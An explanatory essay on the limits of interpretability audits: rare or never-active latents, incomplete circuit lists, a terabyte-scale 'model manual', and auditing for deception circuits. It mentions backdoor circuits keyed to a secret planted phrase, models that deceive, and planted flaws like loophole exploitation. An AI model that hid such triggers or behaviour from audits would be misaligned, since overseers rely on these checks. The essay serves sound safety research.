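In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and 30 percent were active at most 200 times. The share that was never active fell to 5 percent when they used passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, and to 1 percent with text closer to the model's training data. Their method shows the labeling model 40 examples of each latent being active, so labeling a latent that is active once in a billion tokens would take about 40 billion tokens of text.

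A circuit that responds to a secret phrase planted during training is even harder to check, because ordinary text might never contain the phrase. Even if the list included the circuit, the checkers would have to work out its purpose without seeing it active.

The list may also be incomplete, as every list researchers can produce today is. If a network had a billion circuits, a list that was 99.9 percent complete would omit a million of them, probably the rarest.

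The usual way to look for gaps is to run the model with only the listed parts and measure how much its output changes. Leaving out a rare circuit hardly affects this measure. If the omission raises the loss by 5 on one token in a million, the average loss rises by 0.000005. The measure also becomes less informative as models grow. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the same change in output probably means far more of the internal structure is missing in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. It suggests that researchers spend time talking to the reduced model to find out what it now does worse.

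### A manual as large as the model

A complete list would also be very long. In a discussion of Sparsify, Lee Sharkey's interpretability research agenda, a critic argued that we should perhaps expect a 10-terabyte model to need a "model manual" of about 10 terabytes. Sharkey aims for short, sparse descriptions, but a description can be shorter than the alternatives and still be enormous.

A person who read 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 13,000 years to finish such a manual. A defender of the agenda accepted the estimate and suggested that AI systems could do most of the work. Ten terabytes of text is roughly 2.5 trillion tokens, and at the prices Paulo and colleagues report for a Llama model, reading it once would cost less than a million dollars. Understanding the text would be harder, because the AI system would have to relate entries that may be terabytes apart. People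 would also have to trust the system's conclusions, which brings back the problem of language models grading their own work.

The defender also argued that many uses don't need the whole manual. An audit for deception might only require finding the deception circuits and detecting when they are active, which could mean explaining 0.0001 percent of the network. That is ten megabytes of the manual, or a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Other uses might need nearly all of it, such as developing interpretability methods that keep working when someone trains the model against them. The critic thought relying on AI systems was plausible, and probably necessary for such ambitious work, but still wanted researchers to acknowledge how large the description would be.

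The 0.0001 percent figure is only an illustration, and an auditor would first have to find the right part. Starting from examples of deception helps, because the auditor can see which circuits are active in them. This works less well for kinds of deception nobody has an example of.

A targeted search can establish that a particular circuit exists. If auditors find a circuit, change it and see the model stop deceiving people, they have good evidence of a fault and perhaps a way to monitor it. They don't need to understand the rest of the network, although it may contain other circuits for the same behavior. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded without needing a list of the model's circuits, some of them with the help of interpretability tools.

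But these teams knew there was something to find. When auditors find nothing in an ordinary model, either it has no flaws or they missed some. Exercises with planted flaws can help distinguish the two. If auditors find 95 of 100 planted flaws, a clean result is fairly strong evidence against flaws of the same kind. It is weaker evidence against flaws that arose unintentionally in training, which may be harder to find.

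Checking a random sample of the listed circuits can also support a limited claim. If three million randomly chosen circuits all pass a reliable check, researchers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a million on the list is harmful. In a list of a billion circuits, that still allows up to a thousand harmful ones. To rule out harmful circuits on the list, researchers would have to check every one, and that still wouldn't cover combinations of circuits or circuits missing from the list.

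Amodei's long-term aim is more modest than enumerative safety. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it alongside training and other tests. In April 2025, Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A scan could meet that goal without a complete list of features and circuits, but it would not show that every circuit in the model is harmless.
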